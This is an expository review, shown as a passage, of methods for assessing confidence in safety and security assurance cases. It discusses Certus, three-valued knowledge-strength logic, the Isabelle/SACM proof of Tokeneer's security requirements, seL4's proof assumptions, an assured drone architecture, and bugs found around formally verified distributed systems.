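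Graydon and Holloway's more basic objection is that anyone who proposes a technique must show that it gives trustworthy results. Graydon and Holloway found little evidence of this. In one experiment, 31 master's students assessed argument steps on a five-point scale. The technique's answers differed from the students' by about 0.7 to 1.1 points, roughly as much as the students' own answers varied when they repeated an assessment. This is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same data to set the technique's parameters. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but this is only their opinion.

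Bloomfield and Rushby report no experiments on their new method. They have shown that it handles particular counterexamples, but not that its figures are reliable enough to decide whether a system should enter service. They recommend it for less ambitious purposes, such as comparing arguments and deciding where more evidence is worth gathering. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* chose an earlier version of their method partly for such comparisons, which might be useful even if the absolute figures aren't.

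Overlooking a shared assumption can also lead an assessor to choose the wrong design. Suppose the choice is between the lift where either controller is enough and a lift with one mechanical lock, for which confidence is 0.95. An assessor who overlooks the shared switches will calculate 0.979 for the two controllers and prefer them. The correct figure is 0.898, so the lock is better.

### Giving a doubt a strength

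Bloomfield and Rushby resolve defeaters before they calculate anything, whereas *Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) includes them in the calculation. Certus is a small programming language for stating how much confidence people have in each part of an argument and how that confidence passes up the argument. Users state confidence in words, from "zero" through "low", "med" and "high" to "certain". Each word stands for a fuzzy set, a range of values with blurred edges. In one illustration, values from 0.6 to 0.8 count fully as high, and values a little outside count partly.

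Words such as "med" and "high" still need definitions. In their worked example, Diemert and Weber translate a belief of 0.6 as "med", although 0.6 is fully "high" in the illustration.

A defeater in Certus is a negative premise with its own level of confidence. An author can have low confidence in a doubt that isn't very credible but can't be ruled out. The author writes rules, called cases, that set a claim's confidence for each combination of confidence levels beneath it. For a claim challenged by a single defeater, Diemert and Weber use a rule that reverses the level, so low confidence in the defeater gives high confidence in the claim. Unlike the Baconian count, this rule never gives more than "high", however weak the defeater is, because removing one doubt is not enough to make a claim very credible.

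Because authors could easily write a bad rule, Certus begins by checking every rule against twelve rules for handling defeaters that Diemert, Weber and two co-authors published in 2024. Certus's built-in averaging operation shows why this check is needed. It scores the levels from 0 for "zero" to 6 for "certain", gives defeaters negative scores, and rounds the average down. Taken literally, this means that evidence at "very high" (5) and a defeater at "zero" (0) average to 2.5, which rounds down to 2, or "low". A doubt that nobody believes would then lower the claim by three levels, a result the check should reject.

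Diemert and Weber try Certus on part of an assurance case for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. One branch argues that the system behaves well within its known scope, and the other that it has no unknown interactions with the rest of the car. If confidence in the second branch is at least high, confidence in the parent claim equals confidence in the first. Otherwise, it equals the lower of the two. A reader can understand this rule and object to it more easily than a table of weights. An earlier Bayesian calculation for the same fragment gave 0.39, which Diemert and Weber call consistent with the Certus result but perhaps a little low. They say that Certus still needs studies of whether practitioners can use it and whether its results are trustworthy.

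Taking the lowest confidence level among the subclaims avoids counting doubt about a shared assumption twice. If confidence in the door switches is "med" and everything else is "high", both controllers get "med" and so does their parent. But separate doubts don't add up either, so a parent with twenty subclaims at "high" would also be "high". A Certus rule can refer only to the nodes directly below it, so an author can't write a special rule at the parent for switches two levels down.

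### Strong knowledge or "uncertain"

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, object that a probability doesn't show how much the assessor knew when choosing it. An assessor might give 0.9 for the door switches after years of inspections or as a sensible guess, and the result of the calculation would be the same.

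They call a claim true or false only if strong knowledge supports that verdict, and otherwise uncertain. Knowledge is strong if it meets four conditions:

- The evidence is plentiful and representative and points one way, and people have looked for counter-evidence.
- Its interpretation is uncontroversial.
- Its source is trustworthy and has no conflict of interest, or an independent party has verified it.
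- The methods are recognised and correctly applied, or independent experts have approved them.

If the knowledge is weaker, assessors can still treat the claim as an assumption, provided somebody has a reliable way to enforce it, or to detect when it becomes false and respond. If the developers can't do this, it may be reasonable to require somebody else to do it.

Values then move up the argument much as in Assurance 2.0. The main difference is how a step uses its justification, which corresponds to a sideclaim. If the justification is true, the parent takes the value of the argument beneath it, whether true, false or uncertain. If the justification is false or uncertain, the parent is uncertain. "False" can therefore pass upwards. An ordinary step in Assurance 2.0 doesn't allow this, because a claim can still be true when the argument for it fails.

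One example is a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. The top claim is that it detects cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure up close. The evidence is strong that the tool and experts find cracks at similar rates in the same test photographs. The argument also depends on the photographs covering at least the areas planned for close inspection, which the developers can check and control. But nobody knows whether experts would find more cracks on the real structure than in photographs, so both the justification for using photographs and the top claim are uncertain. A comparison with experts at the structure would help reduce this uncertainty, but more photographs of the same kind wouldn't.

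In the lift example, uncertainty about the switches makes the claims about both controllers uncertain, and the parent claim is then uncertain regardless of whether it needs both controllers or only one. This removes the double counting, but it no longer shows how much the switches matter. Hafver and colleagues recognise that one could turn their rule into a probability formula to see which uncertainties have the most influence, but they advise against it because the figures would look more precise than the knowledge behind them. Instead of ranking the uncertainties, they say that no case should be accepted while any remain.

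They have not yet tested the method on real cases, but their condition for assumptions suggests that engineers could add a second sensor to each lift door and stop the car whenever the two disagree, instead of debating whether 0.9 is right for the switches. The engineers would still have to check that no single fault could make both sensors signal "closed" when the door is open.

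## Tokeneer: a machine-checked proof inside a written security argument

Developers can also write a proof and an assurance case in the same document and have a proof assistant check it. A proof assistant is a program for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its core, the kernel, checks every step of every proof, so a fault elsewhere in the program can't make it accept an invalid one (*Formal verification of the S-two AIR*, 2026). Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle in this way on Tokeneer, a secure-entry system that researchers use as a benchmark for verification methods (*Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM*, 2020).

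### A door with six requirements

The Tokeneer ID station controls the door to a secure enclave. A visitor presents a card, called a token, which holds certificates for the visitor's identity, clearance and fingerprint. The station checks the certificates, takes a fingerprint, and unlocks the door once the visitor has removed the token. It can also write an authorisation certificate to the token, which lets the visitor skip the fingerprint check. Administrators have their own tokens. An administrator with the role of guard, for example, can override the lock.

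Praxis High Integrity Systems and SPRE Inc. developed the station more than fifteen years before the 2020 paper. They wrote a formal specification in the notation Z, refined it into a design, and programmed the design in the language SPARK. After an independent assessment, Tokeneer achieved level 5 of the seven assurance levels in the Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating security. The security claims are that the station meets six requirements:

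| Requirement | What it demands | Proved by Foster and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SFR1 | The latch is unlocked only for a valid user token or a guard's token | Yes |
| SFR2 | When the latch unlocks automatically, the time is close to the user's permitted entry period | No |
| SFR3 | An alarm is raised whenever the door or latch is insecure | Yes |
| SFR4 | No audit data is lost without an audit alarm | No |
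| SFR5 | Certain audit records always come before certain others | No |
| SFR6 | Configuration data and the floppy disk change only while an administrator is logged on | Yes |

The original documents contained only semi-formal arguments for the three proved requirements. The Isabelle model has 60 state variables, 38 top-level operations and 30 invariants (statements that every operation must keep true). Showing that the operations do so took several hundred small proofs, most of them automated.

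### Claims with a status and a link

Foster and colleagues wrote the assurance case using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a standard from the Object Management Group that defines the parts of an assurance case and how they may connect. SACM covers GSN and similar notations and has elements for recording who produced a piece of evidence, when, and with which tool.

Every claim in SACM has one of six statuses. "Asserted" is the default. "Assumed" means the author takes the claim as true without supporting it here, "axiomatic" means the claim needs no support, and "needs support" means the author hasn't finished supporting it. "Defeated" means somebody has refuted the claim, and "as cited" means it refers to a claim made elsewhere. The links between claims have statuses too, so an author could mark the step from the lift theorem to the moving car as defeated while leaving the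 theorem alone. Authors set these statuses by hand. The rules of Assurance 2.0 determine how a defeated claim affects the claims above it, but none of the checks that Foster and colleagues describe does this.

Isabelle/SACM lets an author put a link to a theorem inside an English sentence. When Isabelle processes the sentence, it checks that the link points to an existing theorem and not, say, a definition. It also checks that the parts of the assurance case connect as SACM allows. For example, evidence may support a claim, but an inference may join only claims or other assertions.

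Isabelle repeats these checks whenever somebody edits the document. If a change to the model breaks a proof, the theorem disappears, and Isabelle reports an error at the evidence that refers to it and at anything that refers to that evidence. A GSN circle labelled "formal verification" would look the same after such a change.

However, if someone changes "unlocked" to "locked" in the English wording of a claim, Isabelle reports nothing as long as the link still leads to a theorem. It also reports nothing if someone weakens the formula behind the theorem but keeps the theorem's name, provided the weaker version also has a proof.

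### From a sentence to a theorem and back

In English, SFR1 requires the station to possess an administrator's token with the role of guard or an acceptable user token whenever the latch is unlocked. A user token is acceptable if it has a valid authorisation certificate, or if it has the three ordinary certificates and a matching fingerprint.

Before proving anything about this, Foster and colleagues model the station. They divide the model's variables into those for the station's internal records and those for the physical things it monitors or controls, such as the clock and the latch. Each operation has a condition for running and a list of changes. For instance, the operation that admits a visitor can run when the station is waiting for the visitor to remove the token and the token is gone. It then sets the internal latch variable to "unlocked", and a separate update step copies that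 value to the physical latch.

The next step is to ask when a locked latch can become unlocked. They calculate the weakest precondition, which is the least restrictive condition on the starting state that guarantees a given result. For a visitor, it is:

$$\text{status} = \text{waitingRemoveTokenSuccess} \;\wedge\; \text{userTokenPresence} = \text{absent}$$

This condition doesn't mention a fingerprint. A person who knows the station will reply that it only gets to this status after checking one. But Isabelle considers every state that fits the stated conditions, including a state in which the station is waiting for the visitor to remove the token although nobody has touched the fingerprint reader. To exclude that state, the proof needs an invariant:

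$$\text{status} \in \{\text{waitingEntry},\, \text{waitingRemoveTokenSuccess}\} \Rightarrow \text{authorisation OK} \vee \text{fingerprint OK}$$

If the invariant is true when the station starts, and no operation can make it false, it is always true. Together, the invariant and the precondition imply that the door unlocks for a visitor only if the visitor has a valid authorisation certificate or a matching fingerprint. A similar argument covers administrators. This proves FSFR1, the formal version of SFR1.

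In the assurance case, evidence linked to the theorem supports the claim that FSFR1 holds in any state that satisfies the invariants. This claim is meant to support the broader claim that the station satisfies SFR1, the English requirement. Two other claims serve as context for this step. The first, that the station's operations preserve the invariants, has its own proof. The second, that FSFR1 is a valid formalisation of SFR1, is marked "assumed".

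The condition that the invariants hold, which would otherwise have stayed in the proof files, now appears in a claim that links to the exact list of invariants.

### The invariants that nobody had written

The original specification lacked the fingerprint invariant. It apparently also lacked an invariant that the administrator's half of the proof needs. SFR1 refers to the role on the administrator's token, but the station's operations use an internal record of the role. Without an invariant requiring the two to match, the station could treat someone with an auditor's token as a guard. Other invariants were in the specification but were too weak to support the proof.

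In Z, an author can include an invariant in the definition of an operation, which implicitly restricts the operation to changes that keep the invariant true. In the Isabelle model, each operation is closer to a program, so Foster and colleagues also had to prove that it keeps the invariant. The proof failed for the operation that logs out an administrator until they added an assignment that clears the list of available commands.

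The original developers acknowledged in their document on the security properties that some invariants were missing. They said that writing them "will add little to the assurance of correctness" and would take a lot of time, though they would have done it for a higher assurance level. They seem to have been right about the device, because the new invariants turned out to be provable. Foster and colleagues agree that the omissions don't invalidate the specification and only make it harder to verify.

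But before the proof, that was a judgement. A written argument for SFR1 can go straight from "the station is waiting for the visitor to remove the token" to "the visitor has passed the fingerprint check", and most reviewers would accept it because they know how the station is meant to work. An independent assessment at level 5 had left this gap unfilled. A proof assistant does not accept the step until somebody states the missing premise and proves it.

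This works only for premises that the theorem needs. The lift theorem had a complete proof although the model left out the delay, so Isabelle would not have exposed the omission. SFR2 has a similar problem with time. A visitor who passes the last check still has to remove the token before the door unlocks, which takes time. The original formal version of SFR2 covers one operation followed by the step that updates the latch, but the station's internal clock advances only in a separate polling operation. Time is therefore constant in this part of the model, and a property of it can hold trivially. Foster and colleagues noticed this themselves and left SFR2 unproved, since a meaningful version would have to include polling, during which the clock can jump ahead by any amount.

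### A checked link is not a checked inference

Isabelle checks that each line of the proof follows from earlier ones, but in the assurance case it checks only that the linked items exist and are of types that may be linked. If an author mistakenly linked the claim about SFR1 to the theorem about SFR6, Isabelle would accept the link, because the theorem exists and counts as evidence, and evidence may support a claim.

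The published case contains a mistake of this sort. Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019), in *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle*, an earlier version of the work, define the source of a link as the element that supports and the target as the element that it supports. In the 2020 version, the main inference for SFR1 is, in simplified form:

```
Inference SFR1_S1
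  src  SFR1_Formalisation
  tgt  FSFR1_Verified
```

The link's source is the claim that the station satisfies SFR1, and its target is the claim that the formula can be verified. Read literally, the link uses the argument's conclusion to support its premise. The accompanying text also describes the inference in this direction, but the diagram shows the verified formula supporting the requirement, which is surely the intended direction. The slip is easy to make because GSN draws arrows from a goal to whatever supports it. A human reader is unlikely to be misled, but Isabelle reported no error because both ends of the link are existing claims.

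A theorem can also cover less than the claim it is meant to support. The argument for SFR1 assumes that all the station's operations preserve the invariants, and cites a theorem as support. As printed, that theorem covers the operations for visitors and for administrators' commands, and its proof deals with 32 operations. The model has 38 at the top level, and it lists enrolling the station and logging administrators on and off separately. Those operations may well preserve the invariants too. Isabelle confirms that the theorem exists, but a person has to check whether it covers everything in the claim.

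Foster and colleagues deliberately kept the argument outside Isabelle's logic, because they couldn't have expressed informal reasoning and explanation inside it. Rushby's 2013 version of the control-system case instead puts the argument in formal logic. A prover derives safety from the premises, so reversing a step would make the derivation fail. This is possible because people have already translated each English claim into a logical symbol, and the prover has no access to what the symbol stands for.

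### What remains for a reader to judge

The case for SFR1 follows a pattern by Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai, which divides "the system meets the requirement" into three claims:

1. The formal model of the system is valid.
2. The formal version of the requirement says what the requirement means.
3. The model satisfies the formal version.

Isabelle can check only the last. Foster and colleagues say the others usually require manual review, citing the formal methods supplement to DO-178C.

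For the second claim, a reader has to compare each formula with its English requirement, which requires judgment for all three proved requirements. SFR1 requires the station to "possess" a token, but the door unlocks for a visitor only after the visitor has taken the token out. The formula therefore uses the station's record of the last token presented, which is a sensible interpretation of "possess" but not its literal meaning.

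SFR3 requires an alarm whenever the door or latch is insecure. In the formula, the alarm variable must be on if the latch is locked, the door is open and a time limit has passed, so a door that has just been left open doesn't yet count as insecure. The variable is also internal, and the update step, as printed in the paper, copies the latch and display to the physical outputs but not the alarm. The theorem is therefore about the internal variable rather than the physical alarm, much as the lift theorem was about the motor rather than the car.

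SFR6 allows changes to the configuration only while an administrator is logged on. The theorem establishes that the configuration can change only while an administrator's token is present, which is weaker because a token can be in the reader before anyone has logged on. The proof doesn't cover the stronger statement, which probably also holds because another invariant requires an active role during any administrator's command.

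*Formal verification of the S-two AIR* gives a more basic example of the same problem, which is that a proof assistant might define integer multiplication incorrectly. Every theorem that uses the definition would still have a valid proof, but the theorem wouldn't mean what readers think.

Tokeneer's assurance case states the claim that FSFR1 is a valid formalisation and marks it "assumed", so this doubt at least has a place in the argument. The printed argument for SFR1 has no counterpart to the pattern's first claim, that the model is valid. Isabelle can't detect this gap, because an unwritten claim doesn't create a broken link.

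Foster and colleagues translated the specification from Z by hand. They say it may be possible to prove the two versions equivalent, but that would be further work. They also point out that a complete case would have to cover the steps from the specification to the design and from the design to the SPARK program. Jim Woodcock and colleagues had earlier reported defects in that program and unfinished proofs about it, and had provoked anomalous behaviour with tests that went beyond the conditions its developers expected. The theorem would also remain true if the fingerprint reader hardware accepted a rubber copy of a finger and the latch opened for the wrong person.

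### Proving that the argument itself is sound

More recent work applies proof to the steps that Isabelle/SACM leaves unchecked. In *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025) define a sound assurance case mathematically. A step is sound if its subgoals together imply the goal above them, as Assurance 2.0 also requires. A case is "supported" if every step is sound and every piece of evidence is adequate for its goal. They prove that the top goal of a supported case follows. The reversed inference in the Tokeneer case would probably not pass this test, because somebody would have to show that the verified formula follows from the requirement.

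Checking each step separately would be slow, so they prove templates correct once and reuse them. One template supports a claim that everything in a set $S$ has some property, by dividing $S$ into smaller sets $X_1, \dots, X_n$ and making the claim about each. It comes with a condition:

$$S \subseteq X_1 \cup \dots \cup X_n$$

In the lift, $S$ might be all the landing doors, and the smaller sets might be the doors that each inspector is responsible for. If no inspector was assigned the basement door, the condition fails. If the condition holds, every door belongs to some inspector's set, and the claim about that set covers it. The group also has templates for the results of software tools, including model checkers, and had earlier verified the method in the proof assistant Lean.

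Unlike SACM, their formal language has no "assumed" status. A goal can have evidence, subgoals or nothing beneath it, and a case isn't supported if any of its goals has nothing beneath it. An author who relies on an assumption has to offer evidence for it or leave the case visibly unfinished.

Murphy and colleagues also analyze how a change to the system affects its assurance case. Their analysis labels each part of the case "reuse" if it still holds, "revise" if it doesn't, and "recheck" if the analysis can't determine which. It first works down from the top to find steps that have become incomplete, then works back up from the evidence. Each goal gets the worst label among its subgoals and the step that joins them, where "revise" is the worst and "reuse" is the best.

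They tried this on a family of infusion pumps with optional features, which allowed 20 different pumps. The main claim was that a pump stops delivering the drug as soon as an alarm goes off, and the case had one subgoal for each alarm. They then let users program the infusion rate, which raised the number of possible pumps to 25 and added an alarm for unsafe rates, and they also changed the pumps' visual display. The analysis found that:

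- Existing pumps without a display kept all their assurance.
- For existing pumps with a display, engineers had to recheck the model-checking results.
- The programmable pumps needed a new subgoal, because the case had nothing about their new alarm.

The last result is the most interesting one here because the analysis detected a missing subgoal. It could do so because a query on the model lists every alarm, and the template requires a subgoal for each. A link checker like the one in Isabelle/SACM would miss the omission because all the old links are intact.

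The tool assumes that somebody has already verified the templates, and the theory assumes that somebody can always decide whether a piece of evidence is adequate. If an author writes a step without a template, the analysis marks it and everything beneath it "recheck". Murphy and colleagues designed the pump case as a demonstration, so it is only partial, and they say the method needs trials with engineers in industry. In the part they describe in detail, the claim that the formal property correctly expresses the safety requirement still lacked evidence.

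The analysis also starts from a list of changed models. If the owner of a Tokeneer station replaced its fingerprint reader with a cheaper one and nobody edited the model, the list would be empty, and the analysis would label every part of a case built entirely from templates "reuse".

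## seL4 and a surveillance drone: from a list of assumptions to an assurance case

A proof about an operating system also depends on hardware that an owner might replace. seL4 is an operating system kernel whose developers publish a list of what its proof assumes about the hardware. A kernel controls the hardware and decides which programs may use which memory. seL4 is a microkernel, which means it does little else and leaves jobs such as running device drivers to ordinary programs.

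The central proof, in Isabelle, shows that the kernel's C code behaves as its specification requires. According to the seL4 developers, this rules out whole classes of common programming errors if the assumptions are true. They have also proved integrity and confidentiality. Brecknell's *Explaining the seL4 integrity theorems* describes integrity as an upper bound on write operations, so a program can change only what it has permission to change. Confidentiality means a program can't learn what it has no permission to read. On some processors, automated tools also show that the compiled kernel matches the C code, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

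### Seven assumptions and two more

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives seven assumptions about the kernel's code and hardware. Most of the failures and evidence in the following paragraphs are the author's own examples.

The proof assumes that the kernel's assembly code is correct. The ARM version has about 340 lines of it, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel. If this code failed to restore a register, a program could resume with another program's data. The developers have reviewed the code thoroughly by hand, and an assurance case could add tests that switch between programs and check that the registers are restored.

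The proof also assumes that about 1,200 lines of boot code have put the kernel into a consistent starting state. If the boot code gave two programs the same memory, they could interfere with each other even if the kernel ran correctly afterwards. The developers proved an earlier version of the boot code correct down to an executable specification, which is useful evidence if somebody checks what has changed since.

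One assumption is that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, stays within its operating conditions and hasn't been tampered with. An overheated chip or a cosmic ray can change a bit in memory and make this assumption false. Temperature tests, error-correcting memory and seals on the casing would be relevant evidence, but the kernel's developers can't supply any of it.

The proof separately assumes that the assembly code correctly manages caches and the translation lookaside buffer, and that they have no other effect on the kernel. Caches keep copies of recently used memory, and the buffer keeps recently used address translations. If the kernel withdraws a program's access to some memory but an old translation stays in the buffer, the program can still reach that memory. Engineers could test for this by withdrawing access and immediately trying to use the memory.

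The assumption about virtual memory is more unusual. Virtual memory is the hardware mechanism that keeps programs out of each other's memory and the kernel's, and the developers have fully verified this protection. But it also affects how the kernel reads and writes its own memory. The proof assumes that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, and the developers justify this by proving the conditions it requires. Isabelle doesn't check that their list of conditions is complete, so, as they put it, "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions". An independent review would be the obvious evidence that the list is complete.

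Some devices, such as many network cards, write to memory without going through the processor, which is called direct memory access (DMA). The proof assumes that a system has no such devices or that they don't misbehave. If a faulty driver told a network card to write incoming data over the kernel, the theorem about the kernel's code wouldn't prevent it. The developers say that drivers for these devices must be formally verified, so whoever builds a system on seL4 has to provide evidence of that verification.

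The seventh assumption is that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. It applies only to confidentiality, and the developers know it is false. The proof covers storage inside the kernel but not timing, so a program might infer a secret from how long its own memory accesses take. An assurance case therefore has to limit its confidentiality claim to the channels in the model and include a separate argument about timing.

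The developers also assume that higher-order logic is consistent and that the prover checked this proof correctly. They consider both assumptions very unlikely to be false, and advise anyone worried about the proof to focus on the other seven.

### A drone with an untrusted planner

A system built on seL4 needs its own assurance case. Cofer, Amundson and colleagues generated one for a surveillance drone in *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* (2022). They used BriefCASE, a set of tools that Collins Aerospace and its partners developed for the US defence research agency DARPA. The engineers begin by modelling the system's processors, memory and programs, and the connections between them, in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL).

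A ground station sends requests to the drone's mission computer, which plans the flight, and a separate flight computer carries out the plan. The original mission computer had four software components: a radio, a planner, a waypoint manager that splits each plan into segments, and a link to the flight computer. Analysis tools identified the ground station and the planner as the main sources of attack, which led to seven new security requirements. To meet them, the engineers used BriefCASE to insert filters that let through only well-formed messages, and a gate that accepts messages only from ground stations whose software has passed a remote check. They also added monitors that raise an alert if the planner stops responding or proposes a flight into a forbidden zone. The planner's code is unchanged but now runs inside a Linux virtual machine.

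In *Briefcase Full of Proofs*, Cofer (2021) reports that a separate team's attacks had no effect on the modified drone. The attacks used malformed messages, malicious code in the planner, and malicious code in the ground station. This is encouraging, but the team had designed the attacks for the original drone, and none of them targets an assumption on the seL4 list.

The modified drone depends heavily on that list. seL4 is supposed to ensure that one component can affect another only through a connection in the model. If the planner could write directly into the waypoint manager's memory, it could bypass every filter and monitor.

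### Contracts between components

Each component has a contract, which states what the component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. A model checker called AGREE checks that every component's guarantees satisfy the assumptions of the components that receive its output. It also checks that the contracts together imply the guarantee for the whole system.

Cofer (2022), in *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering*, gives a small example with numbers. The system assumes that its input is below 10 and guarantees an output below 50. Inside are three components:

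- A assumes an input below 20 and guarantees an output below twice its input.
- B assumes an input below 20 and guarantees an output below its input plus 15.
- C adds its two inputs.

The following calculation is not from his slides. Suppose that the system's input goes to A, that A's output goes to both B and C, and that B's output also goes to C. If all the values are whole numbers, the largest possible input is 9, and

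$$A \le 17, \qquad B \le 17 + 14 = 31, \qquad C = A + B \le 48$$

B's assumption holds because 17 is below 20, and the system's guarantee holds too. But if the values can be fractions, the input might be 9.9, A's output 19.7 and B's output 34.6. Every component still satisfies its contract, but the total is 54.3, which violates the system's guarantee. The proof depends on the values being whole numbers, a choice of data type that doesn't appear in any of the contracts.

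AGREE checks contracts against each other, so someone still has to show that each program satisfies its contract. For the filters and monitors, a tool called SPLAT generates the code from the contract and proves that the two are equivalent, down to the binary. Developers write some other components by hand, and the later tools that Hatcliff (2025) presents can also verify source code against contracts.

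Another tool, HAMR, generates the seL4 configuration and the code that connects the components. An automated solver then checks that the configuration contains every connection in the model and no others. Other proofs cover the steps from the configuration to the running kernel.

### One claim in the generated case

Resolute generates the assurance case from the model. Gacek, Backes and colleagues (2014), in *Resolute*, introduced it as a language in which authors write rules about what is enough to establish a type of claim. The software then applies these rules to the components in the model. When an engineer inserts a filter, BriefCASE adds a rule called `add_filter` to support the claim about well-formed messages. The rule has four subclaims:

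| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The filter meets its contract | SPLAT's proof |
| The filter is still in the right place | The current model |
| No other path goes around the filter | The information flows in the model |
| The contract achieves its purpose in the system | AGREE's result |

Suppose an engineer later connects the radio directly to the planner to make debugging easier. The filter's code hasn't changed, so SPLAT's proof is still valid. But the third subclaim fails the next time Resolute runs, and so does the claim about well-formed messages.

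Gacek and colleagues demonstrated this with an earlier drone, in which messages had to pass through a decryption component before reaching the motor controller. They used the same rules to generate the case from two versions of the model. In one version, a safety controller could send messages without going through decryption, and Resolute marked the affected claims as failed. They had to change very few rules when they moved them to the real drone's model, which had seven times as many software components.

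This check is stronger than Isabelle's check of the links in the Tokeneer case, because Resolute determines whether the claim follows from the rules. But the rules are assumptions. Gacek and colleagues say that Resolute can't determine whether they are valid, so experts still have to review them.

### Where the kernel's assumptions go

One of the rules that Gacek and colleagues give concerns the claim that other processes can't alter a process's memory:

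```
memory_protected(p : process) <=
  (property_lookup(p, OS) = "seL4")
```

Under this rule, a process's memory is protected if the model lists seL4 as its operating system. An alternative rule for the same claim requires every process that shares the memory to be memory-safe, which produces a subclaim for each process. The seL4 rule produces no subclaims, so the assumptions, including those about DMA and boot code, don't appear anywhere. At that time, Resolute had no specific place to record assumptions, although the team was considering one.

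By 2022, Resolute allowed authors to attach assumptions, context and justifications to claims. The published diagram of the drone's case has branches for the filters and other added components, and one for HAMR's code generation and its traceability to seL4's separation guarantees. Cofer and colleagues describe this branch only in general terms and don't mention a claim for any of the kernel's assumptions. Cofer's slides show the kernel's proof as a single layer under the other proofs. This suggests that the case cites the proof as one item, but the diagram shows only part of the case, and the rest could contain the assumptions.

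The difference mattered when Cofer and colleagues applied the method to the avionics of a military helicopter, the CH-47F. They wanted to connect wireless tablets without letting an infected tablet attack the other systems, so they put a gateway running seL4 in between. The gateway used the same seL4 source code as the drone but a different processor, and nobody had updated the proofs for it. Cofer and colleagues acknowledge this and expect only minor differences from the existing proofs. But a rule that checks only for the name "seL4" would give the same result for the drone and the helicopter. A separate claim that the proofs cover the helicopter's processor would have stayed open.

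Part of the evidence for such a claim is easy to get, because anyone can re-run the proofs for a specific version of seL4. But someone has to repeat the check when the hardware changes. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes a team running other drone software on seL4 in a simulation with a development board. The team expects the flight hardware to change soon.

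Resolute could carry at least some of the kernel's assumptions. The following simplified rule for DMA is the author's own:

```
dma_safe(b : processor) <=
  forall (d : device). attached(d, b) =>
    (no_dma(d) or driver_verified(d))
```

The rule requires evidence that each device attached to the processor either doesn't use DMA or has a verified driver. If an engineer adds a network card to the model, the claim fails until somebody provides this evidence for the card. A rule that required verified drivers only for devices marked as using DMA would be weaker, because an unmarked card would pass. Neither rule can cover a device missing from the model.

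The drone also needs assumptions that aren't on the seL4 list. The kernel gives each component a fixed time slot, but the system's designers have to work out how long each component needs. On the helicopter, the first estimates for the more complex monitors were too low, and the engineers had to make the monitors faster. An assurance case that listed all seven kernel assumptions could still have missed this problem.

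### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

The seL4 list shows what could go wrong outside a proof. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for actual problems of this kind in three other verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These are research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. The researchers spent more than eight months reading and testing the code.

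They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Five involved communication, three disk operations, and three limits on resources such as memory. Nine of the eleven could make a server crash or hang. Two bugs were in specifications, including one in a test program, and three were in verification tools.

None of the bugs was in the protocols that the developers had verified. Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four unverified systems. They warn against comparing total bug counts, since the unverified systems have many more features and users. But the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied.

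Would written defeaters have exposed the other bugs? The following table is the author's own judgement, made with hindsight.

| What the developers took for granted | Bugs | Would a written defeater have exposed them? |
|---|---|---|
| Networks, disks and clients behave conveniently (for example, every packet arrives exactly once) | 8 | Probably, because an engineer who knows networks or disks would doubt it |
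| Libraries, system errors and memory cause no surprises | 3 | Probably not without unusual tests |
| The specification or test checks the right thing | 2 | One probably, the other only if somebody read the test closely |
| The verification tools run properly and report failures | 3 | Only if somebody tested the tools |

Chapar is the clearest example in the first row. Its algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers sent updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. If the network duplicated an old update, the server could apply it again and overwrite newer data. The developers replied that their guarantee holds if the network behaves as their model assumes. That is correct, but if someone had raised the doubt that "UDP may deliver a packet twice", it would have been hard to dismiss.

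A bug in Verdi would have been harder to foresee. A server crashed when another server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up. The code that crashed was generated from verified code, but it ran out of stack memory, and the proof didn't cover stack use. An author might well have written "the program may run out of memory", run an ordinary test and marked the doubt as removed.

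IronFleet's servers carried out each request only once, but the specification didn't require them to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers already knew about the omission and disagreed that it was a bug. In Goodenough and Weinstock's schema, the omission belongs under the doubt that the proved statement may not be equivalent to the intended property. Recording it there would have warned users who expected the guarantee.

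A worse problem was that IronFleet's build tool could report that a program had passed verification when the prover had crashed, even if the program asserted something false. The general doubt "the proof has a bug" covers this, but an author could easily answer it by pointing to the prover's good reputation. Running the tool on a program with a false assertion while the prover was failing would have revealed the problem.

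Fonseca and colleagues recommend this kind of test. Their toolkit duplicates packets, interrupts disk writes and checks that the verifier rejects what it should. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they built it after studying these bugs, so the figure doesn't show how well it would find new ones.

Their study also can't show how often seL4's hardware assumptions fail, because they excluded bugs in hardware and operating systems. It is more relevant to the code around the kernel. The helicopter's engineers had to write the network adapters and message proxies by hand, because commercial networking technology was too complex to generate code for. These components connect verified software to an untrusted network, and Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs in places like this.

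## Do reviewers and language models find missing assumptions?

We can say only in hindsight that a written defeater would have exposed a bug like the one in Chapar. Better evidence comes from applying one of these methods to a real case without knowing what the case lacks. BlackBerry QNX did this in 2018, when it renewed the safety certification of its operating system.

### More than twenty problems at QNX

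Hobbs (2019) gives QNX's own account in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*. Between 2010 and 2016, the company prepared six assurance cases for the system and wrote the argument for each one twice. It wrote one version in GSN because external auditors expected it, and the other as a Bayesian network because its own safety engineers wanted to see doubts and the relative weight of the evidence. The auditors accepted all six cases.

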